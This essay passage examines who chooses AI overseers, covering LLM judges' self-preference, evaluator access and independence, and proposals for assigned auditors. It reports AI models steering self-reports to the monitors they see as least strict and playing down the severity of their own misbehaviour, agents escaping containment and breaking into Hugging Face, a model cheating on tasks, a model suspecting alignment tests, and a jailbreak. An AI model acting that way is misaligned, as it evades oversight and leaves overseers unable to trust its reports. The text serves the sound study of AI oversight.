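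Human graders are not consistent either. Feng and colleagues had judges compare the same pairs of answers in both orders. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best models they tested in 2025, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, while human graders were inconsistent about a third of the time on complex tasks. The models' inconsistency fell by 16% when they first wrote down their own criteria for a question. A mandate can evidently make an overseer more consistent even if the overseer wrote it, though consistent judgments can still be wrong.

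### Judges that favour their own kind

An LLM judge has no reason to be grateful for its appointment, so the obligation effect in its usual form probably doesn't apply. But the judge may favour answers that it or a related model wrote. This bias resembles the liking that decision makers in the gift experiment felt for the producer who had sent them a gift, though it can arise without one.

Researchers call this self-preference. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports self-preference in every model tested, all of which handle images as well as text. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a relatively strong preference for its own output and GPT-4o a relatively weak one. The study also found signs that models favour others in their family. Among judges built on Qwen, a Chinese model, nine of the twelve scores for how much one judge favoured another's output were positive. This is weak evidence,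 because twelve coin tosses give at least nine heads about 7% of the time.

When a model judging answers prefers its own, it is hard to tell whether it is biased or its answers are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of judges and model families, describes two ways around this problem. Some researchers use tasks with a verifiable answer to check whether a judge prefers its own output even when that output is wrong. Others adjust statistically for the quality of the answers. Earlier work also links self-preference to familiarity, as a judge may rate a text more highly if it would have been likely to produce that text itself.

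A judge may also favor model-written text in general. Suppose models A and B each compare model-written texts with human-written ones. Model A picks its own text 70% of the time and B's 62% of the time. Model B picks A's text 68% of the time and its own 61% of the time. A's choices alone might suggest self-preference, but both judges favor model-written text, and both pick A's text more often than B's. Self-preference is what remains after allowing for these shared preferences: (70 − 62) − (68 − 61), or one percentage point. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (October 2026) examines data of this kind from research on bias between AI systems and reports no detectable self-preference.

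The choice of judge depends on why the judge is biased. If models favour others from their own family, a company can avoid the problem by using another developer's model as the judge, or reduce it by choosing the judge at random from several developers' models. Neither would help against a preference that all the models share, and some of the overseers would then have to be human.

The prompt also matters. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling an answer as the judge's own work or as another's biases the verdict, and that the bias can run in either direction. The prompt should therefore leave out the author's name, though a judge could still favour a familiar style.

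Self-preference may also have affected the comparison of ten models and three prompts. Gemini 3.7 Flash was by far the most lenient judge, and another Gemini model had written all the answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff mention this possibility but can't test it, because they had answers from only one model. If Gemini 3.7 Flash is lenient only towards answers from other Gemini models, it would judge answers from another developer's models much more strictly.

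### Letting a model choose its monitor

In all of these studies, people picked the judge, but Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, let the overseen model pick it. They tested four models, two from DeepSeek and one each from OpenAI and Moonshot AI, on 150 tasks designed to elicit misbehaviour. Some tasks contained a hint pointing to an answer, or what looked like a leaked solution. Others asked for advice and included a detail about the user, such as her age, that might bias the recommendation.

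The models could report their own misbehaviour to a monitor. They could choose between an AI monitor and a human one in one version, and between an AI monitor and three humans, described as junior, senior and lead, in the other. GPT-5 read each full session and decided whether it warranted a report.

When reporting was optional, the models reported only about 16% of the cases that warranted it. That was too few reports to study which monitor the models chose, so Golchin and Wetter looked at two other conditions. In the first, the model had to use at least one of the monitoring tools. In the second, the prompt said that the model's evaluation depended on doing so. The number of reports rose to about 87% of the number of warranted cases in the first condition and 147% in the second, so the models in the second condition also reported many things that needed no report.

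Most models strongly favoured the AI monitor over the human one. When they could choose among three humans, they sent the most reports to the junior, far fewer to the senior and almost none to the lead. The DeepSeek models still preferred the AI monitor to the junior. OpenAI's model sent most of its reports to the junior, and Moonshot's did so for two of the three kinds of misbehaviour. Golchin and Wetter conclude that models systematically choose the monitor they perceive as least strict. They also cite Taylor and colleagues, who found that models trained to exploit flaws in their grading preferred lenient graders.

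This would be a small version of the old Gujarat system. But nobody measured how strict any of the monitors was. The models saw only the monitors' names, and each tool only confirmed that the model had called it. The idea that an AI monitor is lenient is inferred from the models' choices, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results suggest that leniency depends very much on which AI is monitoring.

The models may also have matched the monitor to the size of the problem, as an employee might report a small mistake to a junior colleague rather than the head of the department. They described nearly all of their misbehaviour as minor, including 474 of the 478 reported cases that GPT-5 rated as medium or high in severity. If the models misjudged how serious the cases were, they could have picked a junior monitor without preferring leniency. The results would look the same if they had played the cases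 down to justify a lenient monitor.

The models' explanations don't help much. They often said that an AI monitor was more efficient and less of a burden than a human. Golchin and Wetter call these reasons confabulated, because the tool descriptions don't mention efficiency or burden. But human reviewers usually are slow and expensive, and a model could have learned this from its training data.

The order of the options is another possible cause. In the sample prompts that Golchin and Wetter print, the four monitors appear in the order junior, senior, lead and AI, so the two popular choices were first and last. Language models are known to be sensitive to the order of options. A better test would shuffle the monitors, state how strict each one is, and include a strict AI and a lenient lead.

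A company can avoid the problem for now by assigning the monitor itself. This gets harder when AI agents start other AI agents to help with a task, since the first agent may also decide who checks the work. Kolt points to a rule in the common law of agency that a human agent may normally appoint a subagent only if he reasonably believes his principal consents, or in an emergency when he can't reach her. He thinks the rule could perhaps be adapted to AI, though it would not solve every problem of delegation. One version might let an agent hand out work freely but leave the choice of monitor to the principal or a lottery.

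## Outside evaluators of AI companies in 2026

The large AI companies choose which outsiders test their models, as the plants in Gujarat once chose their auditors. Fees give the companies less influence than they gave the plants, because some evaluators, including the prominent nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), take no fees from the companies. But a company can still choose its evaluators by granting or refusing access to an unreleased model, and often also to the training records and the people who built it, which evaluators need to do their work.

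The company is therefore both the overseen party and the appointer. The principal is less clear, since governments, customers and the public may all rely on the results, but none is a party to the contract.

### How a company engages an evaluator

In the autumn of 2026, no law required AI companies to let outsiders evaluate their models. The European Union's AI Act only recommends it, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, so companies decide whether to allow an outside evaluation. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals".

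The company also decides what kind of work it wants from an evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between confirming the company's own tests, testing the model independently with other methods, and supplying expertise or extra staff. An evaluator has the most freedom when it uses its own methods. If it only confirms the company's tests, it can report that the evidence is weak, but the company has already decided what to look for.

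OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives an example of confirmation. Before releasing a model that anyone could download and modify, OpenAI retrained a copy to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. It asked outsiders to review this experiment rather than repeat it, because few organisations outside the big AI companies have the necessary equipment. OpenAI changed parts of the experiment in response and published its reasons for rejecting other suggestions.

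Evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement before they see anything confidential. By default, OpenAI gives them models that are ready for the public. If it considers deeper access necessary, it may also provide early versions, versions with fewer safeguards, or the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the results, but a company can still reward a lenient evaluator by inviting it back.

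OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. Evaluators may use their work in research publications only after OpenAI approves the text in writing. Confidential information includes the evaluator's own work and the terms of the contract. OpenAI describes the review as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, but the excerpts don't limit its reasons for withholding approval.

When the next model is ready, the company can invite the same evaluator, a different one, or none. It can remove an evaluator it dislikes by not inviting it back, which is much less noticeable than firing an inspector general.

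### Access as a power of appointment

NPR reports that METR has disclosed that working with unreleased models and using companies' products without paying for all the computing "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". CNBC (2026) reports that METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. This funding makes METR less financially dependent on the companies, but donors can't give it access to unreleased models.

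Under the retention condition, an evaluator that refuses fees can still be under pressure to avoid upsetting a company, because it could lose access. Suppose it values future access at 10 and its fee at 3, and a harsh report would raise the risk of losing both by 20 percentage points. Ignoring any discount for delay, it would give up as much as 2.6 to avoid upsetting the company. If it took no fee, it would still give up as much as 2. On these invented numbers, more than three quarters of the pressure comes from access.

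The pressure is weaker on an evaluator that can do much of its work without the companies' help. Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, writes that his group does not depend much on official relationships with AI developers, and that losing them "would be a bummer but by no means an existential threat". There is also some pressure in the other direction, because an evaluator may lose donors or good staff if people think it has become too lenient.

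*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) distinguishes the power to design an evaluation from control over the models, computing and funds it needs. In the twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by government AI safety institutes that the paper studied, evaluators who had the power to design but lacked control over these resources never had more than partial independence. This result follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which requires the ability to run and repeat tests, and the study didn't measure whether anyone softened a finding. But the result describes METR's position fairly well, since a donation can pay for its researchers while the AI company still owns the model.

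#### How limited access makes results milder

A company can also get a milder result from an honest evaluator by limiting its time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model before release. It got four and had to narrow its assessment. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted voluntarily, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

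Computing limits can have the same effect. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested models' hacking skills. When the institute let models process 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) instead of 10 million, their performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. An evaluator using the lower limit would have made the models look less dangerous without hiding anything. OpenAI recommends that reports describe such results as a lower bound, which is good advice but only helps if readers notice the caveat.

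Evaluators could respond by marking down companies that refuse access. But Buck argues that if an evaluator only makes its best guess about what it can't see, a company with something bad to hide benefits from hiding it. If the evaluator instead assumes the worst, Buck argues, its scores no longer accurately reflect the risk, and the company can tell its staff that the evaluator has no idea what is going on. Something like this happened when the website AI Lab Watch gave Google a poor score for security because Google disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind then found the site less credible.

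### METR's unpaid report on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and software. OpenAI then let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood examine its internal records. CNBC reports that METR took no payment for the investigation, which makes the case useful for considering access separately from fees.

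According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three investigators at first had only two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. There was so much material that they left a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which they described in their report as having much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

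Mother Jones treats this as a reason to discount the study, and six days does seem short for an incident of this size. But we know about the weaknesses largely because the investigators reported them. Tomek Korbak, then OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation, later credited METR with revealing the scale of the incident. METR received no fee but had a strong interest in future access, and it still published something very damaging to OpenAI, which had given it access.

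OpenAI may have had little choice but to allow an investigation, since Hugging Face knew about the attack and the public was paying attention. A company that refuses an investigation after a public disaster looks guilty, but its refusal may go unnoticed if outsiders have never heard of the problem. The Hugging Face report is therefore weak evidence about how evaluators behave in ordinary engagements.

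### The September pledges

Evaluators had mostly tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may already be using a dangerous model internally. The risk also depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems secretly work against their developers, therefore asks for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with the same level of access as an employee.

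Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to embed independent evaluators. On 12 September Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same and give them "employee-like access". Most of the largest American technology companies supported the idea, and a voluntary accord at the White House later that month encouraged it.

Anthropic moved first, arranging for staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models act in line with human values. The evaluators are to have employee-like access, but Anthropic pays for their work. NPR points out that Accenture already works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. The two firms' press releases don't mention this possible conflict of interest. A harsh report could cost Accenture that work as well as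 the evaluation fee, although a firm of its size can survive losing one client more easily than a small nonprofit can.

Anthropic justified paying Accenture by saying the work was urgent. According to CNBC, the company also said that long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources", and that it was in talks with METR and other nonprofits that planned to try out elements of embedded evaluation with their own money.

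OpenAI published its expectations for outside evaluators before it named any. On 22 September, it set out four areas for them to test and seven principles for them to follow, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This is sensible for a security hole that criminals could use, but for other findings it mainly lets the company announce the remedy together with the problem.

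### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety: Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as suggesting that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Korbak, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him was the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He said OpenAI gave this reason only verbally and without details. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor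 what AI agents think.

OpenAI rejects both explanations. It said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. It denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

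Both sides connect the dismissals with outside organisations in some way, but they disagree about whether the three broke the rules and whether that was the real reason they were dismissed. OpenAI prefers to keep individual employment matters private and hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't settle either question.

The dismissals may affect future evaluations whoever is right. Evaluators often depend on employees to tell them where to look, and a company can fire those employees even if it can't fire the evaluator's researchers. An employee loses little by staying silent and may risk her job by answering frankly. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones, though this is a second-hand report from someone in a dispute with the company. Still, as with Pennsylvania's judges, a small risk of removal can be enough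 to change behaviour.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use the episode as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not break off the relationship, and six weeks later it included METR among the evaluators it announced.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Its post, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also covers conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and dispute resolution. The table draws on extracts and terms in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and Mother Jones.

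| Assessor | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months; OpenAI selects the employees they may talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), and its monitoring systems | METR sets its own priorities within the selected run, but the scope is narrower than it had proposed |
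| Transluce | What is missing from OpenAI's own alignment tests | Access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will also publish findings |

Goodfire's role looks least like oversight. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a firm that its client might want to buy also has a reason, besides fees and access, to stay on good terms with that client.

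#### What Apollo may see and publish

Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) asks whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, reports that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

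Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

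These terms are much better than those in the 2025 contract excerpts, which made even the terms confidential. Readers still have to trust a lot that they can't check. When an assessor bases a public conclusion on private facts without stating them, Buck calls it "evidence-laundering", a term not meant as an insult. The less evidence readers can see, the more they have to rely on the assessor's reputation, and the more it matters who chose the assessor.

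OpenAI can also influence the evaluation by choosing which employees the assessors interview. Suppose 100 employees work on the systems in question, five of them know about a serious fault, and the assessors can interview 20. If the assessors pick 20 names at random, they have a 68% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If the company picks the names and knows who the five are, it can reduce that chance to zero. It might also exclude all five unintentionally, for example by choosing the people who wrote the official safety documents.

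In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, criticized the assessors' limited access to employees, who she said help outsiders find their blind spots. Only two of the four assessors seemed to her to be really allowed to talk to staff, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which is unlikely to reassure a nervous employee.

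OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both sides may be right, because the assessors have more access than evaluators usually get before a release but clearly less than an employee has. Mowshowitz holds roughly this view, as he welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

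In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale had warned that the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. An inconclusive report would be awkward for the public, since it would neither clear OpenAI nor find it at fault.

### Do chosen evaluators soften their findings?

Evaluators chosen by companies have published many unflattering results, and OpenAI itself cites several. In a METR test that OpenAI describes, the company's GPT-5.4 model at first seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. METR lowered the figure to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that the model had cheated on some tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute found a single method that got GPT-5.5 to answer all the malicious hacking requests that OpenAI had supplied for the test.

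Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose by suggesting that high scores might lead its developers to remove knowledge from it or block its release. The model still answered correctly. But in 52% of these runs, and none of the comparison runs, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested. A lenient evaluator could have reported the good behaviour and left out the suspicion.

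In November, METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of its models. According to NPR, the assessment raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI on its own, and some people responded by calling for new regulation.

Evaluators chosen by the companies they evaluate evidently do publish some criticism, but they could still be softening their findings a lot. The auditors in Gujarat also reported some violations, and only independent measurements revealed how many they had left out. Most evaluations of AI models have no equivalent second measurement, so we can't tell whether published criticism is most of what evaluators found or a small part of it.

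Published reports are also a selected sample. Suppose evaluators write ten critical reports and a company approves six for publication. Readers see those six, which make the company look open, and don't learn that the other four exist. If the contract makes both the evaluator's work and the contract's terms confidential, the evaluator may not be free to complain. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that companies don't withhold findings. Apollo's right to describe the limits of its work should make withholding easier to notice in future.

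Comparing evaluators chosen by companies with evaluators assigned by someone else, all working on the same models with the same access, would settle whether evaluators soften their findings when the company chooses them. There has been little opportunity to make this comparison because companies have had no duty to accept an assigned evaluator. The case for softening therefore rests on incentives that the evaluators themselves acknowledge and on evidence from other kinds of overseers.

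A weaker test would be possible today. Once a model is public, an organisation with no ties to its developer could repeat the tests that a chosen evaluator ran before release. But a gap between the results wouldn't prove that the first evaluator was lenient, since the second might have had more time or a better way of connecting the model to its tools. It also isn't always clear which result a company would prefer, because it may want customers to think its model is highly capable and regulators to think it is harmless. For example, METR cut its estimate for GPT-5.4 by more than half, which made the model look less useful and less dangerous, but also less honest.

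### The case for company choice

Companies and some evaluators argue that few people can do this work. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers.

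The need for this expertise is a good reason to be careful about who may evaluate, but the company doesn't have to choose the evaluator, since a lottery can draw from a list of qualified people, as Italy's does. The scarcity of experts does weaken one benefit of a lottery. Italian towns gained most from auditors who lived far away, and nearly everyone in AI evaluation lives near the companies. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff of AI companies, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. Evaluators chosen by lottery might well have similar relationships.

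Security is probably the companies' best argument for a right to reject evaluators. An embedded evaluator may see unreleased models and the code that trains them, which a rival or a foreign government would want. OpenAI says that such access requires strict controls. A company has good reason to require background checks and reject careless assessors. But it can also use a right to reject people on security grounds to keep out people it finds difficult, and it seldom has to prove its actual reason.

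Speed is a weaker argument for letting companies choose their own evaluators. A company can take only days to engage an evaluator it already knows, while a neutral body might need weeks to appoint one. But the company also sets the release date, so it creates much of the time pressure itself. SecureBio's evaluation would have been less rushed if OpenAI had started it two weeks earlier.

### The case against it

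Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that independence is more than a matter of who pays. An auditor also has to ask whether an unfavourable report will make its business dry up. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom campaigns for government-licensed evaluators, fears that without public oversight evaluators will "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their clients. Mother Jones objects more to control over the investigation itself, because OpenAI can approve the members of some research teams and offers each assessor different terms. (Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which it discloses.)

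Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. The quality of the terms then depends on what each evaluator will accept. An evaluator that insists on 20 days and an unrestricted right to publish may lose the work to one that accepts four days and a review. This can lower the standard of oversight even if no evaluator becomes more lenient, because the company only has to keep choosing evaluators that agree to its terms.

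The AEF-1 standard could limit this if enough evaluators refused to work below it. SecureBio went ahead with a fifth of the recommended time, which suggests that evaluators don't yet refuse, or can't. But it disclosed the shortfall, which an evaluator chosen for its discretion might not have done.

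## Rules that would take the choice of evaluator away from AI companies

In 2026, American states passed several laws that define who counts as a qualified AI evaluator or require a company to hire one, but these laws generally leave the choice of evaluator to the company. Most rules that would take that choice away from companies are still proposals.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys American laws as of October 2026 and proposes a fund that would assign evaluators to companies and pay them. An independent verification organisation is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls for a supervisor inside each AI company who can stop dangerous work and whom the company cannot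 dismiss. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out terms for evaluators who work inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits graded by how much confidence they justify.

The table compares the laws and proposals on the same five questions. "Open" means that neither the proposal nor the survey of the laws settles the question.

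| | Who picks? | Who pays? | Who can dismiss? | Who sets the scope? | Who gets the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Company, if it wants an evaluation | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Company | Company | Company, each year | The law | Open |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Company | Company | Company | Open | Open |
| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | Open | Open | Open | The law | Open |
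| EU AI Act, Commission's experts | Commission | Open | Commission | Commission | Commission |
| Fund administrator | The fund's committee | Companies, through compulsory fees | An oversight body | Evaluator, with the oversight body's approval | Company and oversight body; the public gets a short statement |
| Supervisor with a stop | Open | A pooled fund | Not the company | A contract | Company's leadership, then an independent body |
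| Embedded assessments | Company and evaluator, by agreement | Open | Open | A contract, with room for further requests | Company, then the public in detail |
| Graded audits | Open | Open | An oversight body, by withdrawing accreditation | Auditor, within a standard process | Company's board in full; the public gets a summary |

### Laws that leave the choice to the company

California's row in the table is mostly open because its new laws regulate evaluators, and SB 813 doesn't require anyone to use an evaluator. Under SB 813, an organisation can ask the state's Government Operations Agency to designate it as a verifier if it shows "expertise, independence, and documented methods". AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

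Connecticut is trying out a similar scheme with at most five approved verifiers. A company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it. This gives companies a reason to seek verification, but also to look for a lenient verifier.

Illinois goes further by requiring large AI developers, from 2028, to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with the state's safety rules. The auditor must be competent and financially independent of the developer, but the law doesn't name a body to decide who qualifies. If the developer pays the auditor and can hire a different one the next year, the auditor is financially independent only in a narrower sense, such as owning no shares in the developer. One of the safety rules requires developers to publish their own approach to catastrophic risk, so a developer may also write part of the standard for its own audit.

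Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must similarly "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. Brundage and colleagues note that this duty depends on whether the companies can find such evaluators.

In September 2026, Donald Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that calls for an outside auditor, according to the Associated Press. Kalkar and colleagues see it as an endorsement of the existing system, in which companies choose and pay their own evaluators.

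All of these rules set the evaluator's mandate or limit who is eligible. Such rules may achieve little, as the example of credit rating agencies shows. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid government-designated agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. The agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings.

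A longer list of approved evaluators can even make matters worse. Suppose evaluators' thresholds for flagging a violation are spread evenly between 50 and 80, where 50 is what the mandate requires, and the company knows who is lenient. If n evaluators are on the list, the most lenient has an average threshold of

50 + 30n/(n + 1)

That is 70 with two evaluators on the list, 75 with five and almost 79 with twenty. A lottery would give an average of 65 however long the list was. A longer list therefore gives more choice to a company that wants a lenient evaluator.

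Strict licensing could reverse this result. If the state admitted only evaluators with thresholds between 50 and 60, the most lenient of five would have a threshold of about 58, which is better than what a lottery among unscreened evaluators would give. But the state would have to recognise which evaluators are lenient, and an evaluator can have expertise and well-documented methods and still be lenient.

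### Evaluators whom somebody else assigns

The EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission a stronger power. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose AI model on its behalf, and the company has no say in who they are. The Commission doesn't have to use this power, so companies will probably still arrange most evaluations themselves.

In the United States, the nearest equivalent is the FRONTIER AI Act, which was still a bill in October 2026. It would require the largest developers to have organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce assess them every six months. If companies could pick from the licensed organisations, this would resemble the Illinois law with a better list to choose from. If the department assigned them, companies could no longer choose their evaluators.

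The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, would also protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. This would stop companies from using the courts to punish a harsh report, but the same protection would cover an evaluator that carelessly passed a dangerous model.

#### How the fund would work

Kalkar and colleagues give the most detailed plan for moving both appointment and payment. A law would make AI companies pay fees into a fund, much as American drug companies have helped pay for the official review of their products since 1992. The process would then run as follows:

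1. Qualified evaluators bid for a job by submitting a plan with the questions, methods and evidence they would need.
2. A committee with fixed terms and rules on conflicts of interest checks each bidder's expertise, staffing and security, and compares prices only among those that pass.
3. If several bidders qualify, the committee rotates the work or holds a competition.
4. The company may object to the choice only if it can document a conflict of interest or a gap in qualifications.
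5. The fund pays when the evaluator reaches agreed milestones, whatever the findings.

The fund's administrator would see how well evaluators did in quality reviews but not what they found, so it couldn't reward them for favorable findings. An oversight body would do these reviews by re-examining a random sample of evaluations, along with the highest-stakes ones and those that drew credible complaints. Gujarat dropped this kind of check when it turned the audit experiment into policy. Here, the reviews would give evaluators a reason to be accurate, because their next assignment would depend partly on the results.

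Bidding also uses information better than a lottery does, since the committee can prefer an evaluator that is good at the particular job. But this gives the committee discretion, which somebody may try to influence.

The company's right to object could matter a lot in a small field. An evaluator would qualify only for specific kinds of work, so perhaps only two organisations could assess whether a model helps people make biological weapons. A single successful objection would then determine which of them gets the job. The committee would have to demand good evidence of a conflict, particularly because nearly everyone in the field knows somebody at the companies.

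Under this scheme, the public would get only a statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limitations, plus anonymous findings combined from many evaluations. Charnock and colleagues would give the company more say in appointing the evaluator, but want evaluators to publish detailed reports, with supporting evidence, at least every quarter. Companies could redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The two proposals could be combined, since an assigned evaluator could also publish detailed reports.

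#### Money that the company has already given away

A company can also give up some control without a law. Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep content. Meta funds the board through a trust that initially received $130 million over six years, and Meta can't take the money back. The trust holds the members' contracts, and its trustees must agree before anyone can end one.

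Individual members of Meta's Oversight Board are protected from dismissal, but Meta periodically has to add money for the board to continue. A company that can't fire its overseers may still be able to let their funding run out. A compulsory fee would avoid this problem, which is why Kalkar and colleagues want legislation.

### A supervisor whom the company cannot dismiss

Most evaluators can only report what they find. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the companies' plans for embedded evaluators with bank supervision and find three things missing from the plans. A bank supervisor doesn't depend on the bank's willingness to pay, can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately force the bank to act.

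They propose that each AI company have an internal team paid by a pooled fund. The team would take any concern first to a named senior person, then to the company's board and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. One person, who would not report to the chief executive, could stop the company from starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting AI agents act on their own outside a closed test environment.

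Such a supervisor doesn't need to please the company to keep this job, but job security also protects a supervisor who does nothing. Switzerland's financial regulator had concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want the supervisor's decisions not to act to be recorded and open to review.

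Their term sheet would give the independent body five to seven members with fixed three-year terms. Only a majority of the other members could remove a member. No contributor could provide more than 20% of the budget, and no AI company or fund under scrutiny could have a seat.

The term sheet is much less precise about appointment. It doesn't specify who chooses the members or whether they can serve a second term. Italy's municipal auditors also had three-year terms, and the hope of a second gave them a reason to please the mayor.

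The 20% limit requires at least five contributors. If there were exactly five, each paying 20%, and one left, the others would each be paying 25% of the remaining funding, so the body would have to find another contributor or break its own rule. The proposal would make this less likely by letting asset owners such as pension funds contribute as well as AI companies.

The body's job is also unclear. According to the term sheet, it would only judge companies' public answers about who controls their systems, and would not regulate or set standards. Elsewhere in the paper, it runs the pooled fund, hears the supervisors' most serious concerns and defines what counts as a complete review. Those tasks need far more staff and expertise than the term sheet suggests.

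#### Starting with a contract

Rosenbacke and colleagues would begin with a contract because laws take time. They cite the New York clearing house, an association of banks that examined its members before the United States had a central bank. It published its findings and could suspend or expel a bank that failed. Legal supervision of banks came later.

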